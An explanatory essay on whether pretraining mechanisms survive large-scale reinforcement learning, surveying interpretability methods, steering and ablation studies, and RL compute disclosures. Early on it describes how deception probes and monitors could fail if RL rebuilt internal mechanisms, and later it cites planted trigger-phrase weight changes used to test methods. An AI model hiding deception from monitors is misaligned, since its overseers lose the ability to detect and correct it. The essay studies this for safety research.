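# What evidence could settle whether pretrained mechanisms persist when reinforcement learning is scaled to frontier levels

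## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further for particular uses. During the first stage, pretraining, the network acquires internal components with recognisable functions, such as copying a name from earlier in a passage. Researchers call a component, or a group of components working together, a mechanism once they have shown what it causes the model to do. Developers now often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Studies of small RL runs mostly find that the model still uses the mechanisms from pretraining afterwards. It is an open question whether this stays true when a developer spends as much computing power on RL as on pretraining, because the largest runs are private and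 outside researchers can afford only small ones.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how the question became pressing. After progress in scaling up pretraining slowed, companies began training pretrained models with large amounts of RL. This shift led to OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.

Much safety work depends on the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, and describes a gap between what models can do and our understanding of how they do it. One tool for narrowing the gap is the probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to flag something like deception. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) expect such tools to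 keep working on Anthropic's models because a model that behaves deceptively should represent the deception much as it represented deceptive people in its pretraining text. If heavy RL replaced that representation, a probe could keep giving low readings while another part of the network produced the deceptive behaviour. The same problem applies to monitors and published circuit analyses.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

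*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the training stages of its reasoning model in order: pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge and varied body of text. Midtraining continues this on narrower data, often code, mathematics and text laid out as instructions, blended with general text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) and *OctoThinker* (2025) both note that midtraining has no standard definition and supply their own; *OctoThinker* includes preparing the model for post-training among its purposes. Midtraining matters here because a model could pick up the habit of checking its arithmetic from worked solutions at that stage.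 If researchers then compared the finished model with a checkpoint from before midtraining, they would wrongly credit RL with the habit.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs written by people or by another model. Preference tuning trains it towards the better of two answers. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts, called rollouts, which are rewarded according to an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or a test passes.

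*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* assumes that each stage uses less data than the one before, with the final stage often smaller by orders of magnitude. This is a fair description of ordinary fine-tuning, but in frontier RL the last stage may no longer be small, at least in compute.

### One RL update, worked through

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) sets out the arithmetic of a common RLVR method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts one problem several times, and each rollout gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of its group:

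advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts of one problem and three are correct. Correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.77. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct rollouts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

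Clipping and a divergence penalty limit the size of each update. Clipping removes any further gain once a rollout's probability has moved a set distance from its value at sampling. With a clip range of 0.2, raising a correct rollout's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain. The penalty applies to divergence from a frozen reference model, usually the one that RL started from. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which applies GRPO to questions about video, describes this penalty as a way to stabilise training and limit drift.

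If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain a success. When a group contains exactly one success, that rollout's advantage is 2.65, twice the advantage in the example. Both sides of the dispute can cite this arithmetic, because RL has to start from things the model already does at least occasionally, but it amplifies rare successes strongly.

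The advantage applies to a whole rollout and contains no information about the network's internal mechanisms. Training could make a correct solution more likely by activating an existing mechanism more often or by building a new one.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Suppose a model doing a long multiplication writes a wrong partial product, then writes "wait" and redoes the line. Researchers call this backtracking.

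A feature is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an interpretable property. For example, a backtracking feature would be a direction along which the activations grow just before the model writes "wait".

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. One kind of component is the attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. A backtracking circuit might consist of attention heads that compare the new product with earlier digits, and a later layer that turns a mismatch into the backtracking feature. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit more strictly, as the smallest part of the network that still produces the behaviour when the researcher corrupts everything outside it.

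A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature, and one might be active mostly during backtracking. The dictionaries are usually large, but *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used only 5 to 50 entries so that each would represent a broad kind of reasoning step.

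A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once, such as a model before and after RL. Each dictionary entry has a separate direction for each model. If the backtracking entry's direction has almost zero length in the earlier model, RL may have added the feature that entry represents.

Steering adds a feature's direction to a model's activations, and ablation removes it. If steering with the backtracking direction makes the earlier model go back over its work, the direction can cause that behaviour. If ablating the direction stops the RL-trained model from correcting itself, that model depends on the direction to do so.

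Ablation and steering can give different results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified a small set of arithmetic features whose ablation substantially reduced mathematical accuracy, but concluded that the reasoning depended on a computation sustained over time, which adding one fixed vector could not reproduce. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is absent.

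### Two expectations about large-scale RL

On one view, RL mainly adjusts when existing mechanisms fire, and more RL would adjust that timing further. Venhoff and colleagues argue for this view most clearly, for the models they tested. They built hybrids in which the base model (the model before any post-training) writes the text. Wherever the base model and the RL-trained model predict different next tokens, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) applied to the RL-trained model's activations selects a kind of reasoning step, and a matching steering vector nudges the base model towards it. Across four base models and their RL-trained counterparts, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap on average while steering roughly 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's outputs, the hybrids closed 11% of the gap. In two of the RL pairs, picking the kind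 of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of mechanism mattered.

Results varied widely around the average. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, the 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 95.5%, against 69.5% for its base model and 97.2% for the RL-trained model. On the two harder mathematics sets, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter hybrids recovered only 49–60% of the gap. The rest might reflect new mechanisms or only imprecise vectors, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The vectors were also optimised to match the RL-trained model's next tokens, so the claim that the mechanisms were already in the base model is an inference from how well the vectors work there.

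The best reason to expect reuse to survive at scale is that RL trains the model on its own attempts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* cites recent theory that such training keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour than SFT does. Marks and colleagues also argue that deep learning probably favours adapting an existing structure over building a competing one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses.

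The opposing view is that enough optimisation builds new mechanisms or overwrites old ones. The best argument for it is that RL can build mechanisms from scratch. Marks and colleagues, who set out the case for both sides, point to networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. They expect massively scaled post-training to make models less like their pretrained bases, and think the idea that post-training only draws out existing abilities may hold less well over time. However, their impression, which they did not measure, is that their own reuse-based account of how assistants behave did not become a worse predictor during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

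Others state this expectation more firmly. The online essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that weak RL may look like selection among characters learned in pretraining, but that this description fails completely under strong RL. It says the transition between the two is what to study. A comment in the online discussion of *the persona selection model* cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development in which RL starts to have a significant effect as RL compute overtakes pretraining compute.

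Small-scale experiments also support novelty. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model on chains of symbol rewrites and then rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. They saw the same in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, when it simplified logic expressions. After RL, 16 attempts were enough to reach compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. This is strong evidence of new behaviour but weaker evidence of new mechanisms, since a model could reach an unfamiliar solution by chaining familiar steps. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looks inside the network and traces groups of specialised attention heads that emerge during post-training.

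*Select and Improve* (2026) supports a position between the two camps. Its models first learned through SFT to solve short problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways. Under RL, models with only one strategy applied it to longer problems but levelled off at about 60% accuracy (forwards) or 50% (backwards), because RL had no better strategy to select. Models with both strategies improved on every type of problem. Selection explains part of that gain, but the models also got better at backward reasoning on the problems it suited. Whether an improved mechanism still counts as the old one depends on the criterion for persistence.

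### What earlier work established

The evidence for stability predates the argument about RL. In February 2024, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* examined entity tracking, the ability to recall what a text has said about a particular thing, such as which box holds the apple. Fine-tuning on arithmetic greatly improved this ability, but the base and fine-tuned models used the same circuit, and each group of attention heads played the same role in both. The improvement came partly from richer information about position, which helped the heads attend to the right object.

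Marks and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 in which an SAE trained on a pretrained model usually worked well on its post-trained version. They also caution that if reused representations are easier to interpret than new ones, current methods will find reuse disproportionately often. This caution applies to most of the literature on the question.

Tigges and colleagues traced circuits through pretraining in Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens. One of their four tasks gives the model "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and expects "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head in that model, which predicted the next item in a sequence,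 faded late in training just as a different head took over. Performance and the underlying algorithm both remained stable. In the models that learned the name task, the algorithm's main steps continued to account for over 70% of the measured effect.

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported a case in which individual parts changed while the procedure they carried out stayed the same. They note that the tasks were simple enough for very small models, that all the models came from one family, and that harder problems might be solvable by a wider range of algorithms. They did not study fine-tuning or any other post-training. The entity-tracking work covered fine-tuning on arithmetic, but none of these studies tested a large RL run.

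### Where deciding evidence could come from

A checkpoint series, a set of copies of one model saved at successive points in a training run, can show when a change happened as well as whether it happened. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that about 86% of the total strengthening of features occurred in the first 50 steps, along with most of the change in answer formatting. When the researchers restarted from an apparent plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Someone who stopped at the plateau would have concluded that RL had taught the model little beyond formatting.

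Scaling experiments on open models go further by deliberately varying the amount of RL while holding the starting model fixed. If the share of the gain that pretrained mechanisms can explain falls as the amount of RL increases, that trend is evidence about larger runs, provided it can be extrapolated. Other researchers can repeat and challenge these experiments, but academic budgets keep the runs well below frontier scale.

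The only reinforcement learning runs at frontier scale are internal to AI laboratories. Developers can inspect their own weights and whatever checkpoints they saved, and an outsider needs the same access to test a laboratory's claim that pretrained mechanisms persist.

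## Stating persistence as a claim that can fail

A laboratory that reports that pretrained mechanisms persisted through a large RL run could mean at least four different things:

- The weights barely moved. A researcher can check this by comparing the weights in two checkpoints.
- The feature directions remain. A probe or steering vector made for the model before RL still works on the model after RL.
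- The circuit still does its old job. For example, the attention heads that copied a name before RL still copy it afterwards.
- The new behaviour runs on old components. Whatever RL improved, such as checking a calculation, depends on mechanisms that the model had before RL.

The dispute over large-scale RL concerns new behaviour, so the claim to test is that components formed in pretraining produce that behaviour. Stability in weights, directions or circuits is easier to measure, but none of these guarantees that the claim is true.

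### Where the four meanings come apart

Tiny weight changes can stop a model from using a working mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning, to train the small language model GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text. The model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means an identical direction.

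Before DPO, Lee and colleagues found vectors in the network that promote insults and swear words. The network adds each vector to its activations only to the extent that the activations match a trigger, called a key. DPO left the vectors and their keys almost unchanged. Many small shifts across the layers moved the activations away from the keys, so the network added less of each vector. Reactivating the vectors made the model toxic again. The weights, directions and old mechanism all persisted, but that mechanism did not produce the polite behaviour.

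*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in synthetic tasks. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over an intact capability, and a few steps of further training on a relevant task brought the capability back. However, bypassing may only partly explain how DPO reduces toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) traces the reduction in Llama-3.1-8B to four groups of neurons. Some of them promote the opposite of toxic language, and DPO increased their activation.

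A model can also keep information while the direction that encodes it changes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued training small models, and probes fitted to them fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-70m's pretraining. A reading of one layer had an explained variance of 0.91 at the checkpoint it was fitted to and −0.86 at the other, which is worse than always guessing the average. After a rotation, the second figure rose to 0.73. Rotation does not always break a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a case where probes still worked on the distilled model.

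Neither Dingeto's experiment nor the Pythia comparison involved RL, but both show that a failed probe is weak evidence that a mechanism has been lost. A researcher should try realigning the activations before drawing that conclusion. The map used to realign them has to be simple, because a flexible enough map could compute the property itself and produce a false match.

In other cases the direction stays roughly the same but its effect changes. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and a version trained by SFT on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They ran the same reasoning traces through both models and derived a steering vector from each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracks. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either vector made the fine-tuned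 model backtrack, but neither ever made the base model do so. The base model already had the direction, but it led to backtracking only after fine-tuning. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it is at most one part of the mechanism.

Pretrained steps can also combine into a new procedure. In the symbol-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, pretraining taught single steps, such as shortening "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". During RL the model began to shorten "bae" to "a" in one step, which joins the two. These joined steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. In the follow-up with Qwen3-4B, the model correctly applied one kind of logical shortcut in 7 of 9 test circuits, although its training had never demonstrated or required it, so at least in that experiment the joined steps were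 more than memorised strings.

Whether this counts as persistence or novelty depends on whether one counts parts or procedures. The models' written output cannot show whether the network runs both old steps internally or has learned a separate rule that skips them.

Circuit comparisons need to account for the overlap expected by chance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* searched for the attention heads that carry answers to science questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and repeated the search after RL and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The RL model kept about 68% of the original circuit's heads and the SFT model kept 52%. But the original circuit contained just over half of all the heads in the model. A random set of heads as large as the RL model's circuit would include about 51% of the original circuit, and one as large as the SFT model's would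 include about 46%. RL still preserved more than SFT, but its overlap was only about 17 percentage points above chance.

The same study measures faithfulness, which is the performance of a circuit on its own divided by the performance of the whole model. The RL model's circuit scored 1.12. Because that circuit was identified after RL, its high score does not show that the old circuit still works. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* tested this more directly by evaluating the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models. In Vicuna-7B, roughly the same circuit was enough. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B still had the circuit but needed additional components to reach their full performance.

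### Reuse, addition and replacement

Results like the one for Goat-7B do not fit a yes-or-no question about persistence. Three rival claims cover the possibilities better:

- Reuse: RL changes when and how strongly existing mechanisms act, and they carry the gain.
- Addition: RL builds new mechanisms that carry a substantial part of the gain, and the old ones stay in use.
- Replacement: new mechanisms carry the improved behaviour, and the old ones are idle or gone.

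| Test | Reuse | Addition | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate old mechanisms in the RL model | The gain disappears | Part of the gain survives, unless the new mechanisms need the old ones | The improved task suffers little |
| Steer old mechanisms in the pre-RL model | Most of the gain returns | Part of the gain returns, then stronger steering stops helping | Little of the gain returns |
| Look for features with no earlier counterpart, and ablate them | There are few, and removing them costs little | Removing them costs part of the gain | Removing them costs most or all of the gain |

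The exception under addition matters when, for example, RL builds a new error detector that reads the output of an old arithmetic circuit. Ablating the arithmetic circuit would also disable the detector, so the whole gain would disappear, as it would under reuse. Only ablating the detector itself would distinguish addition from reuse.

Finding a feature with no earlier counterpart takes two measurements. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes the standard one, the relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of a crosscoder entry's directions in different checkpoints on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper then sets the feature to zero at each checkpoint and measures the effect on the correct answer, which matters because a new feature may do nothing useful. Dictionary methods can also make an old feature look new.

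New triggers, which determine when an existing mechanism runs, are harder to classify. *Select and Improve* found that RL can route different problems to different strategies that the model saw in pretraining. If RL built a new component to do this routing, a strict reader could count it as addition, while someone who holds that RL teaches a model when to reason would count it as reuse. Researchers can use either convention if they choose it before seeing the results. The stricter one is more useful for safety work, because a new trigger could activate deception in situations where the model was honest before RL.

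### The recovered fraction and the hybrid models

The steering test needs a number. The recovered fraction is the share of RL's gain that a researcher can reproduce by intervening on the pre-RL model with components it already has:

recovered fraction = (steered score − base score) / (RL score − base score)

If RL started from an SFT model, that model's score should replace the base score. Otherwise the fraction mixes the effects of two training stages.

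For example, Venhoff and colleagues built a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that scored 75.7% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The base model scored 63.9% and the RL model 87.6%. The hybrid therefore gained 11.8 of the 23.7 percentage points between them, a recovered fraction of about 0.50.

The fraction exceeds 1 if the steered model beats the RL model, and it is negative if steering lowers the score. It is unreliable when RL's gain is small. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained only 9.3 points on MATH500, so a one-point error in the steered model's score would move the fraction by about 0.11. For the 32-billion-parameter model, which gained 34.7 points, the same error would move it by about 0.03.

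The hybrids rely on steering vectors that Venhoff and colleagues trained beforehand, one for each of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. They ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and marked every token where the two models would have chosen differently. They then trained the vectors and a small network that sets the steering strength on the marked tokens.

The controls suggest that the recovery depends on both the vectors' directions and the positions where they are applied. In the two RL pairs tested, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, using random directions of the same length reduced the recovered fraction from about 0.77 to −0.28 and −0.13, respectively. Steering at random positions gave −0.08 for the smaller model and 0.28 for the larger one.

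The 76% average for the RL pairs combines models of very different sizes. Over the three test sets, the recovered fraction was about 95% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 81% for the 1.5-billion, 62% for the 7-billion and 68% for the 32-billion. The larger models also had more to recover on the harder problems, so this pattern doesn't clearly show that reuse weakens with size. But the variation does make 76% an unreliable estimate for a frontier model.

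QwQ-32B fits the reuse claim poorly, because its hybrid recovered only about 20% of the gap. Its developers trained it with SFT on reasoning demonstrations and then with RL, a sequence closer to Olmo 3's than to RL applied directly to a base model. Venhoff and colleagues steered the original base model, so the low figure could come entirely from the SFT stage. Steering a checkpoint from between SFT and RL would settle whether it does.

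### Borrowing a few decisions from the RL model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) intervened on the text instead of the activations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. RL raised average accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

In the main test, the base model and the RL model both receive the same text at every step. The base model samples the next token as usual unless the two models' most likely tokens differ, in which case the RL model's token is used. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.44%, a recovered fraction of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09). On MATH-500, three pairs of models gave fractions between 0.87 and 1.07.

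The RL model usually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.23%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. Keeping that opening and using the base model's own top choice wherever the two models later disagreed gave 14.74%. The remaining 3.7 points therefore depended on which tokens the RL model chose.

A simple rule that imitated the RL model's habits by inserting "Wait" at set places cut accuracy to 4.48%, less than half the base model's score. Zhang and colleagues also examined successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts, and found that about three quarters of the replacements in them were ordinary changes of wording.

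The 0.905 figure fits the definition of a recovered fraction only loosely, because the RL model uses its whole network, including anything RL added, to choose each borrowed token. Responses in this test averaged 6,217 tokens, of which the RL model chose roughly 250. If RL had built a new mechanism for noticing mistakes, its results could enter the text through those tokens, and the base model would continue from them. The hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues are a stricter test because the RL model can select from at most 15 directions, although it still does so throughout the solution. With "Alright", the RL model plays no part once generation begins, so the 35% figure, though smaller, is better evidence about what the base model can do by itself.

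### Sufficiency is only half of the claim

A high recovered fraction shows that old mechanisms are enough to produce the gain when given the researcher's guidance. It does not show that the RL model produces the gain that way, because the RL model could reach the same score as the steered base model through a new mechanism.

The results of Zhang and colleagues include a sign of this. With 256 attempts at every problem, the token-borrowing system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model, and gave more varied answers. The two systems had nearly the same accuracy on single attempts, but their distributions of solutions clearly differed. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish whether RL creates reasoning paths that the base model lacks.

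To show that the RL model depends on the old mechanisms, a researcher has to ablate them in that model and see the gain disappear. The researcher should compare this with ablating random directions of similar size, because almost any damage can hurt a long calculation. Steering experiments need the same kind of control, because Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write "Wait" more often.

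Low recovery is also ambiguous, because the vectors may be poor. A method that can't steer even the mechanisms the model certainly has would recover a low fraction whichever of the three claims is true.

### Weighing a result

A worked example with invented probabilities shows how much a result should change someone's mind. The same calculation works with better estimates.

Suppose a reader thinks reuse and replacement equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A study then reports a recovered fraction of at least 0.8 in a model with an RL compute ratio of 1, meaning that RL used as much compute as pretraining. The reader judges that such a result has a probability of 0.7 if reuse is true and 0.1 if replacement is true. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities:

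1 × (0.7 / 0.1) = 7

The odds are now 7 to 1 in favour of reuse, or a probability of about 88%.

Now suppose the method often misses new mechanisms, perhaps because the steering vectors are flexible enough to imitate their effects or because the RL model passes too much information to the hybrid. High recovery would then be common under replacement as well. If its probability under replacement is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the odds of persistence are 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75 to 1, so the same published number implies a probability of about 64%.

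A fraction below 0.8 is also weaker evidence against reuse if the method is blind. It moves the odds to 0.3 / 0.6, or 2 to 1 against reuse, compared with 0.3 / 0.9, or 3 to 1 against, under the original probabilities.

Leaving addition out also makes reuse look more probable than it should. Suppose a reader gives all three claims equal prior probability and thinks high recovery has a probability of 0.4 under addition. With the original method, high recovery then puts reuse at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1), or about 58%, addition at 33% and replacement at 8%. This makes replacement unlikely but leaves both reuse and addition plausible, and only ablation can distinguish them.

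The argument therefore depends heavily on how often the method reports high recovery when RL has built something new. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting known changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small weight changes, each giving a model a hidden topic that appeared only after a trigger phrase. They used all but 100 of these changes to train an add-on that makes an altered model describe its own change, then tested it on the remaining 100. Because they had planted every topic, they could check whether the descriptions were correct.

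A persistence study could do something similar by training models on procedures that were missing from their pretraining data, then running its steering method on those models. A grammar like the one Abdulsalam and colleagues used would suit this, since they generated all the pretraining data themselves. The researcher would also have to confirm by ablation that a new mechanism had formed.

If 2 of 20 planted models reached a recovered fraction of 0.8, the estimated rate would be 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.32. At the upper end, the odds in the example fall from 7:1 to about 2.2:1, so a convincing study needs more than a few planted models. The planted changes also need to resemble what RL could plausibly build. Goel and colleagues found that an add-on trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news a model had learned, and vice versa.

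### What to fix in advance

Most of the choices described so far could bias a result towards one claim, so researchers should write them down before they examine the RL model.

Researchers should draw the list of mechanisms from the pre-RL model and include a causal test for each one. They should also state which maps are allowed when matching a direction across checkpoints and whether a new trigger counts as a new mechanism. For circuits, they should report the overlap expected by chance. Running the circuit search twice on the same model would show how much of any difference between checkpoints comes from the search.

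The tasks should include some on which RL produces a large gain, because an error of one point in the steered score moves the recovered fraction by no more than 0.05 when the gain is at least 20 points. They should also include problems that the pre-RL model almost never solves, and hard problems, where recovery in the larger hybrids was lowest. Using only easy word problems would bias the test towards finding reuse.

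The thresholds should cover the intervention as well as the score, because a recovered fraction of 0.8 means little without limits on the number of steering vectors, the share of tokens steered and the use of the RL model during generation. The researcher should also show that the method reaches the threshold on test models in which only the timing of old mechanisms has changed.

Finally, each claim needs a result that its supporters agree would count against it. The exact cut-offs are open to argument, but these would be reasonable:

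- Against reuse: ablating components with no earlier counterpart removes more than half of the gain and leaves the model's older abilities intact.
- Against addition: a search that reliably finds planted mechanisms finds no new components that carry more than a tenth of the gain, or the gain survives when the researcher ablates the old mechanisms.
- Against replacement: ablating the old mechanisms in the RL model removes most of the gain, and random ablations of the same size do not.

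## Comparing the reinforcement learning budgets of different runs

Judging a claim about frontier-scale RL requires knowing how large the RL run was. The usual measure is the RL compute ratio, which is RL compute divided by the compute used to pretrain the same model. Researchers can estimate it from token counts.

Compute here means floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums and multiplications that a chip performs. Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from one token takes about 6. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) both use these rules. With N for the number of parameters the network uses on each token:

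pretraining compute ≈ 6 × N × pretraining tokens

RL compute ≈ (2 × N × generated tokens) + (6 × N × tokens learned from)

If the model learns from every token it generates, RL uses about 8N FLOPs per rollout token. N then cancels, and the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute is about 8/6 times the number of rollout tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens.

Pretraining a model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 15 trillion × N = 90 trillion × N FLOPs, so RL reaches a ratio of 1 after 90 trillion / 8 ≈ 11 trillion rollout tokens. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 1.1 billion rollouts.

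Real runs can use more or less compute per generated token than the 8N rule assumes. With a KL penalty, the frozen reference model must also process each rollout, which adds about 2N per token, so a ratio of 1 requires fewer tokens, 9 trillion. Discarding rollouts raises the number required. *Olmo 3* describes an earlier method that generated rollouts for three times as many prompts as each update needed, because groups with identical rewards provide no training signal. At that rate, RL uses 12N per token learned from, or 4N per token generated, and a ratio of 1 requires 22.5 trillion generated tokens.

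Papers also differ in which compute they include. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) plots its results against the compute used for updates and leaves out generation. Under the 8N rule, this omits a quarter of the total compute, or half with threefold oversampling.

### Why GPU-hours give a different answer

Developers seldom publish the number of rollout tokens. When they publish anything, it is usually GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). Olmo 3 is one of the few models for which both figures exist, and they differ by a factor of almost 20.

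In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured 1,120,912 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter base, including SFT, and 8.6% as many (96,561) for the preference tuning and RL that produced the Think model. But the RL trainer processed only about 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion in the main pretraining run. Under the 8N rule, the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute is (8 × 18.7) / (6 × 5,500), or about 0.45%. It would still be below 0.7% if the model generated three tokens for each one it learned from.

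The gap arises because chips sit idle during RL. In a typical large Olmo 3 run, training took up only 125 of the 1,000 seconds in each step. Morrison and colleagues found that the training chips spent about 75% of the time waiting for rollouts. Generation also uses little of a chip's computing capacity. Pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model ran at about 41% of the chips' peak speed, while the generating chips in a two-hour RL benchmark reached about 1%.

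A reader who has only GPU-hours can convert them with an assumption about utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic:

compute ratio = GPU-hour ratio × (RL utilisation / pretraining utilisation)

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume hardware utilization of 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Under these assumptions, a run that used equal GPU-hours for RL and pretraining could have an RL-to-pretraining compute ratio anywhere from 0.03 to 1.3. Olmo 3 falls near the bottom of that range.

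Operations are a better measure than GPU-hours for studying persistence, because GPU-hours include time when chips are idle and do not change any weights. GPU-hours are still useful for comparing runs that share hardware and software.

### What developers have disclosed

Most of the published figures on reinforcement learning budgets come from four sources. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports its own runs and collects figures from DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI. The Allen Institute for AI has published the length of its Olmo runs. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described its models in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

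| Run | Date | Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, 3.75% of pretraining | RL only | DeepSeek's disclosure, as cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| OpenAI, o1 to o3 | 2025 | More than 10 times as much RL compute | Growth between two models, with no comparison to pretraining | OpenAI's disclosure, as cited by Khatri and colleagues |
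| xAI, Grok-3 to Grok-4 | 2025 | A similar increase | Growth between two models, with no comparison to pretraining | xAI's disclosure, as cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | October 2025 | 100,000 GPU-hours | RL only, with no pretraining figure | Disclosure by Khatri and colleagues |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | About 113,000 H100 GPU-hours, or 11% of pretraining | The final 21 days of RL only | Calculated from *Olmo 3* |
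| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than pretraining | All post-training, in an unstated unit | Disclosure by Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of total compute | Everything after the open base, including continued pretraining | Disclosure by Cursor |
| Beam | November 2026 | At most 2.2 times pretraining in GPU-hours | RL, assuming the largest number of chips ran throughout | Calculated from the *Beam Model Technical Report* |

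The table is incomplete. It has no rows for Anthropic, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi or DeepSeek's models after R1, but a missing row does not mean the company has disclosed nothing.

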